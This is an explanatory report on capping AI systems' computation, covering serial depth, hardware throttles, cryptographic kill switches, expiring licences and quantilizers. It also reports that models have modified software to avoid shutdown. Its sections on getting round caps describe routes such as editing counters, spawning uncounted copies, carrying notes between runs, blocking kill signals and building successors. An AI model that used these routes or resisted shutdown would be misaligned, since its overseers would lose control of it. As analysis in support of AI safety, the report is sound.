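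Ordinary language models already have a built-in limit on how many steps of reasoning they can do in a row without writing anything down. A model produces each token by passing information once through a fixed stack of layers. If a chain of reasoning needs more steps than the stack allows, the model has to write something down and read it back. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) measures this limit as opaque serial depth, the length of the longest chain of computation between one human-readable point, such as a written token, and the next.

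To calculate it, they break the network into simple operations with at most two inputs and count the longest sequence in which each operation has to wait for the one before. Operations that can happen at the same time count only once. Adding four numbers, for example, takes two steps, because a machine can add two pairs at once and then add the results. A tiny network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output has a depth of at most 9:

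first layer (2) + second layer (4) + output (3) = 9

For Google's Gemma 3 models, the upper bound on sequential steps between one written token and the next ranges from 4,490 for the version with 1 billion parameters to 11,662 for the one with 27 billion. Doubling the length of the text adds only 20 steps to the largest model's depth. A cap on tokens therefore also caps the model's sequential computation. A 1,000-token answer from the largest model could involve at most about 11.7 million sequential steps.

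Other designs would loosen this limit. In a recurrent network, which passes an internal state from each token to the next, the depth grows in proportion to the length of the text. A model that fed internal states, rather than words, back into itself could reason for much longer without writing anything readable. If such a model also had a permanent memory that nobody could read, the depth would have no limit.

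The answer sometimes depends on whether a model's intermediate work counts as readable. DiffusionGemma, a Google model, produces text by revising a draft over many rounds. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) estimates its depth at up to 608,016 steps if people can't understand the intermediate drafts, 28.6 times the figure for the corresponding Gemma 4 model. If people can understand them, the estimate falls to 23,571 steps, 1.1 times the Gemma 4 figure. Although steps are a low-level quantity, someone has to judge whether the drafts are understandable before counting them.

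Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, propose a rule for settling this before training begins. A point in the computation counts as readable if:

- the model first learned to produce material there that people can understand, such as text or code;
- nobody has since added outputs without such a meaning;
- nobody has changed the model to treat the outputs as a code for some other kind of data.

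By design, the rule does not account for whether ordinary later training has made the text harder to follow, so a low figure doesn't guarantee that people can understand the reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues want developers to track and publish the depth of their models, but do not propose capping it. They find that depth has grown slowly in models whose parameters are public. They also quote OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the depth of its current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Astra's much greater ability therefore can't come mainly from longer chains of hidden steps.

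How well models perform without written reasoning depends on the task. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) compares direct answers with answers given after written reasoning. On two sets of multiple-choice questions, MMLU and ARC (which is unrelated to ARC-AGI-3), written reasoning raised scores by 0 to 4.6 percentage points. The paper also cites a review of more than 100 papers, which found that written reasoning helps mainly with mathematics and symbolic problems. A ban on written reasoning would probably leave most of a model's factual knowledge usable.

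A limit on hidden steps might also leave a model able to do some planning. The chess network that Ruoss and colleagues trained has only 16 layers, yet it played fast chess at grandmaster level. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that, if certain widely believed mathematical conjectures are true, no network of low depth can solve some kinds of planning problem in general. But that result applies to methods that must work on every case, however large, and a trained network needs to do well only on the cases it meets. The limit is therefore more likely to prevent long reasoning about unfamiliar problems than skilled action in a field the model knows well.

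### Average scores and particular dangers

Jones looked for sudden jumps in ability as computation increased and found none, though the smoothness might be peculiar to Hex. The language-model curves are also mostly smooth, but they average over many tasks. Success on a single task can appear abruptly, at a threshold the average doesn't show. For example, AISI's "The Last Ones" is a simulated attack on a computer network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model finished it with a budget of less than 30 million tokens.

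A threshold found with one model also does not apply to the next. AISI reports that, with only 2.5 million tokens, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 almost always completed the longest tasks in its narrower hacking tests, which take a person up to 12 hours. That far exceeds the 2-hour task length estimated for leading models at the same budget. A cap that appeared to rule out half a day's skilled work would not have prevented these two models from doing it.

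A model's failure under a cap is weak evidence that the cap has removed an ability. McFadyen and colleagues deliberately used simple, general methods, so their scores are a minimum for what the models could achieve at each budget. Better software or a better prompt might let a model solve the same task with fewer tokens. To show that a cap removes a dangerous ability, evaluators would have to rule out every such method, which nobody attempted in these experiments.

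A low success rate may also be too high for safety. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. If attempts were independent, twenty short ones would have a 64% chance of at least one success and would use 40 million tokens, less than the single long attempt. Real attempts are rarely independent, because a model fails on some targets every time for the same reason. McFadyen and colleagues found that separate attempts helped least on tasks where the model must build on changes it has already made to its surroundings, as an intruder in a computer network does.

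## Can a cap be built into the chip?

The experiments in the previous section used ordinary software outside the model to count tokens or dollars and stop the run at the limit. This works as long as the model cannot change that software. But an AI agent that looks after a company's computers may need permission to edit files, install programs and restart machines. If its limit is a number in a file on one of those machines, the agent can change the number, reset the counter, or start a second copy of itself whose usage nobody counts.

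*Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma and Forzani, 2026) compares such an agent to an employee who abuses legitimate access. The agent needs broad permissions to be useful, but it could misuse them. *The AI Kill Switch* (Malek, 2026), a student thesis from the same Princeton University project, reports that models have already broken rules in their instructions and modified software to avoid being shut down. The Princeton researchers therefore want to put the limit in the chip's circuits, where programs can't reach it.

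A software limit can be effective if a cloud company enforces it from a separate machine that the agent can't access. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 ways to control models while they run, and finds that retraining a model can remove the controls inside it but not necessarily those on an outside platform. However, these ratings assume that the model's operator cooperates. Ansari considers none of the 20 adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself.

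A limit built into hardware works only if several assumptions hold. The finished chip has to match its design, and nobody must be able to alter its circuits or change the limit through an update. Anyone with authority to raise the limit has to keep the system from gaining that authority. The system must also be unable to move to a chip without the limit, which is the hardest condition to meet while most of the world's chips have none.

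### How the Princeton throttles work

A language model runs in two phases. In the first, prefill, the chip processes the whole prompt at once. It can use each parameter it fetches from memory for thousands of tokens, so it spends most of its time on arithmetic. In the second, decode, the model writes its answer one token at a time. The chip has to fetch the parameters again for every token, so its arithmetic circuits spend much of their time waiting for data.

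Ma and Forzani slow the memory instead of the arithmetic, because redesigning the arithmetic circuits would cost more and slow down every other program on the chip. Three of their four controls act on the L2 cache, a fast memory shared by all the chip's cores that holds copies of data from main memory. The fourth acts on "shared memory", which despite its name is a small, very fast store inside each core.

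They tested the controls in AccelSim, which simulates a graphics chip one clock cycle at a time, and set it up to resemble Nvidia's A100. The test programs were the large matrix multiplications that take up most of a language model's running time. The table gives the results when each control cut its resource to an eighth, or made the cache eight times slower to respond. A flip-flop is a circuit that stores one bit.

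| Control | What it does | Drop in prefill speed | Drop in decode speed | Extra flip-flops | Time to settle (clock cycles) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 size | Closes 14 of the 16 places where the cache can put a piece of new data | 80% | 3% | 5,120 | About 80,000 |
| L2 latency | Holds each request for a set time before the cache answers | 3% | 80% | 10,680 | No figure |
| L2 bandwidth | Makes the cache wait between answers | 66% | 19% | 10,400 | 5,000 to 7,000 |
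| Shared-memory ports | Lets a core use 4 banks of its memory at once instead of 32 | 63% | 17% | None | About 5,000 |

Longer cache delays hardly affect prefill, because the cores have plenty of other work to do while they wait. In decode they have little else to do, so almost all of the delay adds to the running time. Shrinking the cache mainly slows prefill, which uses the same data repeatedly and has to keep fetching it from main memory if the cache has no room. Decode reuses too little data to benefit from a large cache.

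The controls switch in one cycle, but the work takes longer to slow down. Closing places in the cache does not delete the data already there, so the full effect appears only after new data has replaced the old. The paper gives this delay as 80,000 cycles, or about 50 milliseconds. At the A100's speed of 1,410 MHz, however, 80,000 cycles take about 57 microseconds, so the control is nearly a thousand times faster than stated. The paper gives no settling time for the latency control because its measure, instructions per cycle, does not capture that control's effect. Most of the delay it causes builds up at the end of the run, when a few remaining instructions wait for data.

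The researchers also tried lowering clock speeds. Running the chip's internal network at an eighth of its normal speed cut prefill by 87% and decode by 59%, more than some of the controls they chose. They left this method out because it slows all kinds of programs. The memory controls slowed most of the six ordinary programs tested, for tasks such as graphics and scientific computing, much less than they slowed the language models. One physics program was an exception because it also relies heavily on shared memory.

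Two controls can be stronger together, though usually not by as much as one might expect. If each halves the speed and they act independently, a quarter should remain:

50% × 50% = 25%

Most pairs of controls left more than this, because the first control had already created the main bottleneck. A few left less. In prefill, for example, a smaller cache sends more requests to main memory, so slowing main memory as well has a larger effect.

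All these results come from simulation, because no real chip has the controls. Ma and Forzani measured the test programs on a real A100 only to choose representative ones. For whole models, they added up the simulated times of the main operations in DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3-70B and Mixtral-8x7B, and found similar slowdowns. These totals leave out communication between chips. Llama-3-70B takes up 140 GB at 16 bits per parameter, more than an A100 can hold, so several chips would have to share the work. Ma and Forzani do not consider whether a developer could make up for the lost speed by adding more chips.

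### What an 80% drop means

Speed in the study is one divided by running time. An 80% drop leaves a fifth of the speed, so the same answer arrives five times later:

1 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 5

Suppose a model spends 2 seconds reading a prompt and 8 seconds writing its answer. With the latency control at its deepest setting, reading still takes about 2 seconds but writing takes 40, so the total rises from 10 seconds to 42. If the model instead spends 8 seconds reading a long document and 2 seconds writing a short answer, the total rises only to about 18 seconds. An operator who does not know what the system is doing would need to use more than one control.

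A fivefold slowdown may also leave the system too fast to supervise. A model that normally writes 50 tokens a second would still write 10, or roughly 450 words a minute, which is faster than most people read.

Ma and Forzani describe a model's capability as proportional to both the quality and the speed of its output. On this view, a throttled system can either produce the same work more slowly, which gives people time to investigate, or keep up its speed by switching to a weaker model. If the formula is right, an 80% cut in speed with no change in quality should remove 80% of the capability.

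Whether a throttle removes capability depends on the deadline. In Leong's StarCraft experiment, making the model's answers take about five times as long cut its wins from ten games to two, which is close to the formula's prediction. Without a deadline, a throttle may delay the use of a capability without removing it.

AISI's estimates of hacking ability at different token budgets suggest an intermediate case. If a deadline leaves a throttled model time for only 10 million tokens instead of 50 million, interpolating smoothly between those estimates gives a drop in the longest task it can usually complete from about 14 hours to about 5. By this measure, an 80% cut in speed would reduce the model's capability by about 65%.

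Ma and Forzani's formula multiplies speed by quality, which also treats them as more separate than they are. A slow model with enough time can improve its answers by reasoning for longer or trying again. It could instead save time by reasoning less, and Grok 4.6 did only slightly worse at medium effort than at high. The formula is therefore reasonable for tasks with a tight deadline, but it overstates how much a throttle protects people from a system that has plenty of time.

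### Could software get round the throttles?

Ma and Forzani claim that software optimisation cannot get round the controls. The test programs already divide their work into blocks and balance it across the chip, so the researchers expect further rewriting to recover very little speed. A model that switched to a simpler version of itself would be less capable, which is the result the researchers want.

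They argue for this claim but did not test it. A convincing test would give skilled programmers, or a capable AI, time to rewrite the model's software for the throttled chip. The claim is partly right, because no program can make the cache return data sooner than its circuits allow. But a program may be able to produce more answers from the same memory traffic, much as German designers got more fighting power from each ton.

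The study varied how many tokens the chip processed at once, from 128 to 4,096. The latency control was most effective with small groups and the other three controls with large ones. The change came between 512 and 1,024 tokens. This suggests that if only the latency control were on, an AI might regain much of its total output by grouping more work together.

Developers can already do this with speculative decoding, in which a small model guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks them all at once. With 128 requests and eight guesses each, the chip would process 1,024 tokens together. Storing parameters in 4 bits instead of 16 could also help, since the chip would have less data to move, usually with little loss of quality. Ma and Forzani suggest combining several controls for mixed workloads, which would make regrouping less useful. Nobody has measured how much speed a determined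 programmer could recover.

The claim also depends on the researchers' assumption that no software can reach the controls. They consider an attacker who has physical access to the chip, but assume that this attacker cannot alter the circuits. Similar assumptions about software have failed before. Plundervolt, an attack on Intel processors, used software to change the chip's voltage, which caused errors inside an area that was supposed to be protected. The attacking program only needed access to a setting that affected the circuits, not to the protected data.

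### Who switches the throttle on?

In the Princeton design, a chip runs at full speed until it receives a signal to slow down. Used this way, the controls are closer to one of Bostrom's tripwires than to a hard cap, because something must first detect a danger. Ma and Forzani leave detection to other researchers, but they suggest that circuits on the chip might one day recognise dangerous behaviour, or that a trusted authority could send a signal that the chip would check cryptographically. Leaving the controls on permanently would turn them into a speed cap, but it would also slow useful work.

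*Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor* (Forzani, 2026) presents a switch that could receive such a signal. An outside monitor sends a 64-byte message, which the chip checks against a secret key. A counter lets the chip reject old messages that someone has recorded and sent again. If the message is genuine, the chip turns off its computing circuits or slows them down. Forzani built the switch into detailed circuit designs for two simple graphics processors, TinyGPU and VortexGPU, and confirmed that it accepted genuine messages and rejected repeated ones. Checking a message takes about 1,376 cycles, and the added circuits would occupy less than a millionth of a graphics chip's area.

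An AI that recognised the message might try to block it, so Forzani also tried hiding it in ordinary-looking sentences. The chip would recover the message from the numbers a language model uses to represent the sentences' meaning. This did not hide it well, because statistical analysis could pick out the sentences as unnatural, and the program that decoded them behaved differently from a model doing normal work.

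The design has two further weaknesses. Someone with a laboratory might extract the secret key from the chip, and an owner could keep the chip running by disconnecting it from the monitor. A cap is more reliable if the chip stops when it loses contact with the monitor.

### Licences that run out

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes a chip that stops unless it regularly receives permission to continue. It would contain thousands of small "security blocks", each controlling a circuit that the chip needs, such as one that adds numbers or directs data. Each block would work as follows:

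1. It generates a random number and sends it to the authority that issues licences.
2. The authority signs a licence that is valid only for that number.
3. The block checks the signature and adds the licensed amount to its allowance.
4. Each operation lowers the allowance by one, and the block stops its circuit when the allowance reaches zero.

The allowance starts at zero whenever the chip is switched on, so restarting the chip never adds operations. For each block:

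operations performed + allowance left ≤ operations licensed

This gives the same guarantee as the simple step counter, except that the authority can add to the total. Keep the Future Human includes such metered licences, for training or running a model, among the ways of enforcing legal limits on computation. The licence could cover a period of time, a number of FLOP or possibly a number of tokens.

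A metered licence limits the total number of operations a chip can perform, but it limits speed only if each licence is small. Suppose an authority wants a chip to run at a fifth of its full speed. If it issues a fifth of a day's operations every morning, the chip can use them all at full speed in under five hours. If it issues a fifth of a minute's operations every minute, a single licence allows at most 12 seconds at full speed.

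Small licences make the chip dependent on a constant connection. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, so that people have time to repair a broken network or even deliver new licences on a storage device. But a three-day licence also allows three days of work without further approval, and Astra needed only 5 hours for its quickest disproof of an Erdős conjecture. Smaller licences let the authority stop a dangerous system sooner, but they also make it more likely to stop harmless ones by accident.

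A cap built into a chip could slow it down instead of stopping it completely. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a proposal from RAND, a research organisation, in which an expired licence reduces a graphics chip to 1% of its normal performance, so an hour's work would take just over four days. Licences of this general kind have a commercial precedent, since Intel has sold processors with features that customers can unlock by paying.

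Petrie uses many blocks so that an attacker would have to disable most of them without damaging the circuits next to them. Each block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about 0.5% of the 80 billion on an Nvidia H100. Unlike Forzani's switch, Petrie's main design stores no secret on the chip, because checking a signature requires only a public key. Ansari thinks 40,000 transistors may be too few if each block must also resist attacks that measure its power use or disturb its voltage.

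Petrie aims to stop someone from unlocking 10,000 chips or more. That suits a government worried about stolen chips, and Ansari agrees that even a state would find it impractical to edit thousands of chips one by one. A cap on a single AI system is harder to enforce, because a finished model may need only a few chips to run, and unlocking those could be worthwhile even at a very high price per chip.

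An AI system usually can't open a chip itself, so it would be more likely to attack the people and computers that issue licences. According to *Resourced Authority A Mechanism-Design Model for Participatory Governance of Deployed AI Agents* (2026), whoever holds the signing key is the real authority. Petrie suggests requiring several independent parties to cooperate to use it, which would also make it harder for an AI to get a licence by deception or bribery. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) lists forged licences as another danger.

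*Resourced Authority* also includes a maximum, built into the chip, that no licence can exceed. This is the closest of these designs to a hard cap, because it would still hold if someone stole the key. It would also be the hardest to correct if the designer chose the wrong number.

### Limits on connections and speed

Keep the Future Human proposes two more limits: a hardware-enforced list of the other chips each chip may communicate with, and a speed limit on a running model. The two are related because developers often divide a large model among many chips to make it answer faster, and a short list restricts how many chips can share the work. The Princeton throttles, if left on, would also set a speed limit.

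One version of the connection limit would allow fast communication within an approved group of chips but less than 1 GB per second with any chip outside it. Ansari doubts that this would prevent large training runs for long. Companies have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters on computers on different continents, using methods that need little communication. In INTELLECT-1, the computers synchronised only once every 38 minutes. At 16 bits per parameter, a model with 10 billion parameters is 20 GB, so a link at the limit could send a copy in 20 seconds, less than 1% of the time between synchronisations.

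The limit would do even less to stop trained models from exchanging text. At four bytes per token, 1 GB per second carries 250 million tokens per second, which means that many slow copies in separate groups could still work together. A connection list mainly limits how large and fast one tightly connected system can be.

### How close these designs are to working

Ansari rates 20 hardware mechanisms by how ready they are. A rating of "requires R&D" means a mechanism is plausible but has no working prototype, and "speculative" means nobody has a clear way to build it.

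| Mechanism | What it limits | Ansari's rating, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Counting operations on the chip | Total computation | Requires R&D |
| Off-switches that need a licence | Computation between renewals | Requires R&D |
| Restricting connections between chips | How many chips can work closely together | Speculative in the chip; near-term for limits outside it |
| A cloud company's control of customers' access | Computation a customer can rent | Currently deployable |

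Forzani's Princeton thesis, completed within days of Ansari's paper, contains circuit designs that bring a triggered switch closer to a prototype. The circuits do not count operations or check whether a licence has expired.

Keep the Future Human is more optimistic and says that the relevant chips already contain the hardware needed for a first version. Both views may be right, because they concern different levels of security. Nvidia's H100 already counts its operations, measures traffic to other chips and checks that its basic software is genuine. A company that wants to obey a limit could use these features to show that it does. But Nvidia designed the counters to find faults, and their readings are accessible through the chip's basic software. The chip's security features also don't protect it from physical attack.

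One alternative is to put a second processor beside the AI chip, in a case that erases the secrets stored inside if anyone opens it. This "guarantee processor" would monitor every instruction and all data going in and out of the chip. A single strong case is easier to protect than thousands of scattered blocks, but it gives an attacker a single target. Nobody knows how much the inspection would slow the chip. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) develops this idea, but calls its descriptions of possible controls rough sketches and does not claim that all of the controls are practical.

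Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop on-chip controls, and that the new chips would need another 4 years to become widespread. During those five and a half to eight years, a system could still run on older chips that lack the controls.

### Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining

Nvidia has already sold chips with a limit that their owners wanted to remove. In 2021, people were buying its graphics cards to mine Ethereum, a cryptocurrency that then paid people for running large numbers of calculations on their computers, and gaming cards had become scarce. In May, Nvidia introduced Lite Hash Rate (LHR) versions of most of its cards, which mined Ethereum at about half the normal speed, according to Club386's *NiceHash LHRv3 unlock sets free GeForce RTX 3050 and RTX 3080 12GB*.

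An earlier version of the limiter had already failed because Nvidia mistakenly released drivers, the software that operates a graphics card, without the limit, according to TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Announces That They Have Fully Unlocked NVIDIA Lite Hash Rate Cards*. Nvidia then introduced a revised limiter. By August 2021, the mining company NiceHash had restored 70% of the cards' normal mining speed, and in May 2022 it restored all of it on most models. Within weeks it had also recovered about 90% on the two models with Nvidia's newest version of the limiter, as Tom's Hardware's *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB* reports.

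Some miners found a use for the blocked capacity before anyone had fully removed the limit. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's LHR Limiter Has Fallen, But Gamers Shouldn't Worry* describes the mining program T-Rex, which mined Ethereum at 70% speed and used the remaining 30% to mine a second cryptocurrency. This was possible because the limiter restricted one kind of calculation rather than the chip's total capacity.

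Nvidia presented the mining limiter as a hardware measure, but it depended partly on drivers, which owners could change. It also had to distinguish mining from games, so programmers could try to disguise the mining or divide it differently. Owners had the cards at home, made more money if the limit failed, and could share a working method as a download.

A cap on all operations would avoid the second of these problems because it would not need to recognise what a program is doing. The Princeton throttles avoid it only partly. They limit memory for every program, whether or not it is AI, but they barely affect some kinds of work, and a programmer could try to make a language model use memory as that work does.

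The limiter was still useful because it slowed mining for about a year. A temporary cap can be enough when the danger is also temporary. Ethereum stopped using mining in September 2022, four months after the full unlock, so Nvidia did not need the limit to stay secure for much longer.

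## How can an AI system do more than its cap was meant to allow?

Miners had to defeat Nvidia's limiter to get full speed back, but an AI system might get around its cap without touching the limiter. A cap restricts one machine during one run. People who rely on it usually also assume that the system cannot get work done elsewhere, that it starts every run from nothing, that a slow system is a weak one, and that the system cannot change the limit. If any of these assumptions is wrong, the cap can work as designed while the system does far more than the designers intended.

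### Work done outside the capped machine

*Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay about the limits of computation, discusses an argument by the technology writer Ramez Naam that would support resource caps if it were right. Many interesting problems get much harder as they get larger, so with a fixed amount of computation each further gain in intelligence would be smaller than the last. The essay replies that the amount need not stay fixed, because a powerful system can look for more computers. A system could be brilliant at mathematics without a network connection, so the essay goes too far when it suggests that an AI unable to get out of a single machine could not be very intelligent. But a connection makes a system much more useful, so developers give one to many agents.

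Asking for outside help takes very little computation. A model that uses a trillion parameters for each token does roughly 2 trillion operations per token, so it can write a 500-token request with about 10^15 operations. That request could start a data-centre job of 10^22 operations, ten million times as many, but a counter on the model's own machine would record only the operations used to write the request.

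Counting more of what an agent uses can close part of this gap. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), which investigates whether AI agents can turn their abilities into cheap software, gives each agent one graphics chip, a time budget and a budget for calls to a language model. The call budget covers the calls that run the agent and any further calls it makes, and the run stops when either budget runs out. An agent therefore can't save calls by passing its reasoning to another copy of the model. But the call budget doesn't cover calculations on the graphics chip, which only the time budget limits.

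An agent can also get uncounted work from people. *EcoAgent-Bench* (2026), a test of how agents spend money, counts asking a person for help among an agent's expensive actions. An agent that sends a hard question to ten experts and combines their answers uses almost no computation itself. A spending limit would restrict this if the experts charge for their time, but not if they are employees who consider answering the agent part of their job.

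A system may also find an easier version of the task. *Complexity no Bar to AI* gives the example of finding the shortest route through a large number of cities. Finding the exact answer can take an enormous amount of computation, but programs have found a route through 1,904,711 cities that is within 0.05% of the shortest possible length. If a designer based a cap on the computation needed for a perfect answer, a system could stay well below the cap and still get an answer good enough for almost any purpose.

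Changing an AI system's surroundings can also let it do more than its cap was meant to allow. A warehouse robot that is bad at finding its way can navigate well if someone puts barcode labels on the floor. The essay concludes that limiting an AI through its computing resources requires a detailed analysis of how those resources affect its performance on a range of tasks, and of what other resources it can reach.

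### Results carried from one run to the next

Suppose a task needs 30 hours of computation and a cap stops every run after 10. A system that starts from nothing each time will never finish. If it saves its partial results and can resume from them instantly, it will finish at the end of the third run. If it needs an hour to reread them at the start of each later run, it will have done 28 hours of work after three runs and will finish in the fourth.

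Clearing the machine's memory between runs removes only the notes stored on that machine. A system could also leave notes in an email, in a comment in a program it will work on again, or in an answer that a user later pastes back into the conversation. Drexler's plan to restore a system to a saved state after each task has the same weakness. Notes may be a poor substitute for complete memory, as they were for Astra in the ARC-AGI-3 games, but they can be enough to finish a long task.

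A designer could instead cap the total computation over all runs. The system would then have to stop permanently when it reached the cap, even if it was still useful. If the count restarted for each new task, somebody would have to decide whether a request was a new task or a continuation of an earlier one.

Small advantages can also add up over many runs, even if the system keeps no notes. *Complexity no Bar to AI* compares the 2016 version of the chess program Komodo, rated 3358, with Magnus Carlsen, whose peak rating was about 2882. If we treat games as independent and ignore draws, the ratings imply that Komodo would win about 94% of single games and about 99.8% of five-game matches. The same principle applies outside chess, so a cap that leaves a system only slightly better than people at each decision may still leave it very likely to outperform them over hundreds of decisions.

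### Many slow copies

A speed cap makes one system slower, but an operator who wants the work done sooner can run several copies. If a cap makes every machine ten times slower, a job that takes one machine 100 hours at full speed would take 1,000 hours. Ten capped machines could still finish it in 100 hours if the work can be divided evenly among them.

| Job | One machine at full speed | One capped machine | Ten capped machines |
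|---|---|---|---|
| Reading 1,000 unrelated reports | 100 hours | 1,000 hours | 100 hours |
| A job in which 10% of the work must be done in order | 100 hours | 1,000 hours | 190 hours |
| 100 steps, each of which needs the result of the one before | 100 hours | 1,000 hours | 1,000 hours |

Ten copies completely cancel the cap when they can divide the reports among themselves, and make no difference when every step has to wait for the last. For jobs in between, the calculation is a version of Amdahl's law, a standard rule in computing:

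time = full-speed time × slowdown × (s + (1 − s) ÷ n)

An AI system can partly get around a cap on its speed by running many copies of itself in parallel. Suppose a job takes 100 hours on a single fast machine, and a cap makes each machine ten times slower. If a share s of the work must be done in order and the rest is split evenly among n copies, the job takes 100 × 10 × (s + (1 − s)/n) hours. When s is 10%, ten copies need 190 hours, and even an unlimited number would need 100 hours, the same as the single fast machine. When s is 20%, no number of copies can finish in less than 200 hours. A tenfold speed cap therefore still slows the job whenever more than a tenth of the work must be done in order. The formula ignores the time that copies spend communicating, so real groups would be somewhat slower.

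Copies of an AI system can sometimes speed up work that seems to require a strict order, by starting later steps before the earlier results are known. Suppose each step is an experiment with two possible results, and the result determines the next experiment. While one copy runs the first experiment, two others can run the second, one for each possible result, and four more can run the third. Seven copies then complete three steps in the time of one. The number of copies grows quickly, and making up for a tenfold slowdown would take 1,023. The method also works only if each step has few possible results, which is rarely true of original research.

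Copying an AI system is easy. *Complexity no Bar to AI* points out that producing a world-class human Go player takes a search among millions of children and at least 15 years of training, while anyone with a second computer can copy a champion program onto it. Naam suggested that, if designing intelligence is hard enough, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design only a new AI 70% as intelligent as itself. *Complexity no Bar to AI* replies that the AI could copy itself instead and get one that is 100% as intelligent.

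### Building a stronger system with little effort

A successor could have greater abilities than the original AI, unlike a copy. Arbital's *Mild optimization* considers how to build an AI that paints one car pink when asked, and then stops. Giving it a limited goal is not enough. If the AI scores 1 when at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise, it gets no extra score for a second pink car, but it still prefers a 99.99% chance of success to 99.9%. It could therefore use vast resources to make success slightly more certain, perhaps by painting other cars in case something is wrong with the first.

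The designer might instead let the AI accept any plan with at least a 95% chance of success. This is a form of satisficing, which means settling for a plan that is good enough. The rule allows the AI to stop early but does not require it to. The AI could also accept a plan to build a second AI that tries as hard as possible to get the car painted, because that plan would also have at least a 95% chance of success.

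A rule to use little effort doesn't prevent the AI from building a second AI either, because that might be less work than painting the car. Arbital compares this to a very intelligent person who gets lazy and builds an AI to do the job. A hard cap on operations also doesn't solve this successor problem if it covers only the original system's operations.

Arbital proposes counting a successor's effort as part of the original system's. An AI could build another AI that worked just as mildly, but not one that worked harder. This resembles Omohundro's requirement that a limited program start no other computation that breaks its rules. But "successor" is hard to define. Arbital notes that even a thermostat forces part of the world towards a target, so a rule against creating anything that optimises would forbid much ordinary engineering.

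Owners also have good commercial reasons to want successors. An agent that replaces itself with a small program for a routine job saves its owner money. *Agent in a Bottle* tests for this kind of result. The test's time and call budgets end with the run, but the program could keep working for years. A cap on the agent would not limit the program unless someone also capped the machines running it.

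### Choosing a good plan at random

The best-known attempt to solve the successor problem is the quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed in a paper for a 2016 workshop while she was at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's *New paper* (2015) illustrates the danger with an AI that has the goal of winning money on the stock market and is indifferent to whether it causes a crash. A maximiser, which always chooses the plan with the highest expected score, would cause the crash if that made slightly more money. A quantilizer works as follows:

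1. Start with a trusted distribution of actions, such as everything a careful person might do, weighted by how likely that person would be to do it.
2. Rank the actions by their expected score.
3. Keep the actions that make up the top fraction q of the distribution.
4. Choose one of these at random, in proportion to its original probability.

Since the actions that remain made up a fraction q of the original probability, each becomes 1/q times as likely as before, and every other action becomes impossible. For any outcome:

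chance with the quantilizer ≤ chance with the trusted distribution ÷ q

Suppose a careful person might follow any of 1,000 equally likely plans, and one would be a disaster. If q is 0.01, the quantilizer picks at random from the ten plans with the highest scores. At worst, the disastrous plan is one of the ten, and the chance of picking it rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10. A maximiser would pick it every time if it had the highest score. A disaster with a 1 in 1,000,000 chance under the trusted distribution would have at most a 1 in 10,000 chance with this quantilizer.

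The bound also applies to average harm. MIRI reports Taylor's result that the expected harm from a quantilizer that picks from the top 10% is at most ten times that from the trusted distribution, and at most a hundred times for the top 1%. The designer doesn't have to know which actions are harmful, which is an advantage over listing forbidden plans. Ryan Carey's *When to use quantilization* (2019) restates another of Taylor's results, that no method achieves a higher expected score than quantilizing if no action may become more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the trusted distribution.

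Quantilization partly answers the successor problem. MIRI argues that a quantilizer will avoid handing its decisions to a maximiser if doing so is very unlikely under the trusted distribution. Arbital describes this as the main attraction of quantilization. But *Embedded Agency* (2019), a discussion of AI systems that can modify themselves, objects that a quantilizer has no special reason to remain one when it improves itself or builds new agents.

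The protection a quantilizer gives depends on what the trusted person it is based on would do. If a careful accountant would build a powerful AI once in a million working days, a quantilizer based on the accountant would do so at most once in ten thousand days. But software engineers write optimising programs every week, so for a quantilizer based on an engineer, building one would be an ordinary action, and the bound would do almost nothing to prevent it.

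The protection also makes the system less capable. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* explains that a system sampling a single action from the distribution of good people's behaviour is very unlikely to take over the world or to solve problems in quantum chemistry, because both are rare in that distribution. Making q smaller improves performance but weakens the bound in proportion. If a careful person has a one-in-a-billion chance of making a great discovery, a quantilizer with q at 0.01 has at most a one-in-ten-million chance.

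The simplest way to approximate a quantilizer is to take N samples from a trusted distribution and return the one with the highest score. An action can be returned only if it is sampled, so its chance of being returned is at most N times its original probability. Capping the search at 100 options therefore gives the same hundredfold bound as a q of 0.01. The bound holds only if every option comes from the trusted distribution, because if the system generates its own hundred options, all of them could be dangerous.

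The guarantee is also weaker for a series of decisions. Suppose a disaster requires three unusual actions in a row, and a careful person has a 1 in 100 chance of taking each. If the actions are independent, that person has a one-in-a-million chance of causing the disaster. A quantilizer with q at 0.01 could take each action with certainty, because it can make each one up to a hundred times as likely. Applying the method once to the whole sequence would limit the chance of disaster to one in ten thousand, but the system would then have to choose all three actions before seeing the result of any.

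Finally, developers need a trusted distribution. They can't write down everything a careful person might do, so they would probably train a model to predict it. Language-model developers already do something similar when they train a model to earn rewards but penalise it for departing too far from an earlier model that only predicts text. *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) shows that such a penalty no longer reliably controls an advanced system when the trusted behaviour is itself a prediction. In an unfamiliar situation, a good predictor is uncertain what a careful person would do, so it gives some probability to strange actions that the person would never take, and these actions may have the highest scores. LessWrong's *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

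### Limits that a system has to apply to itself

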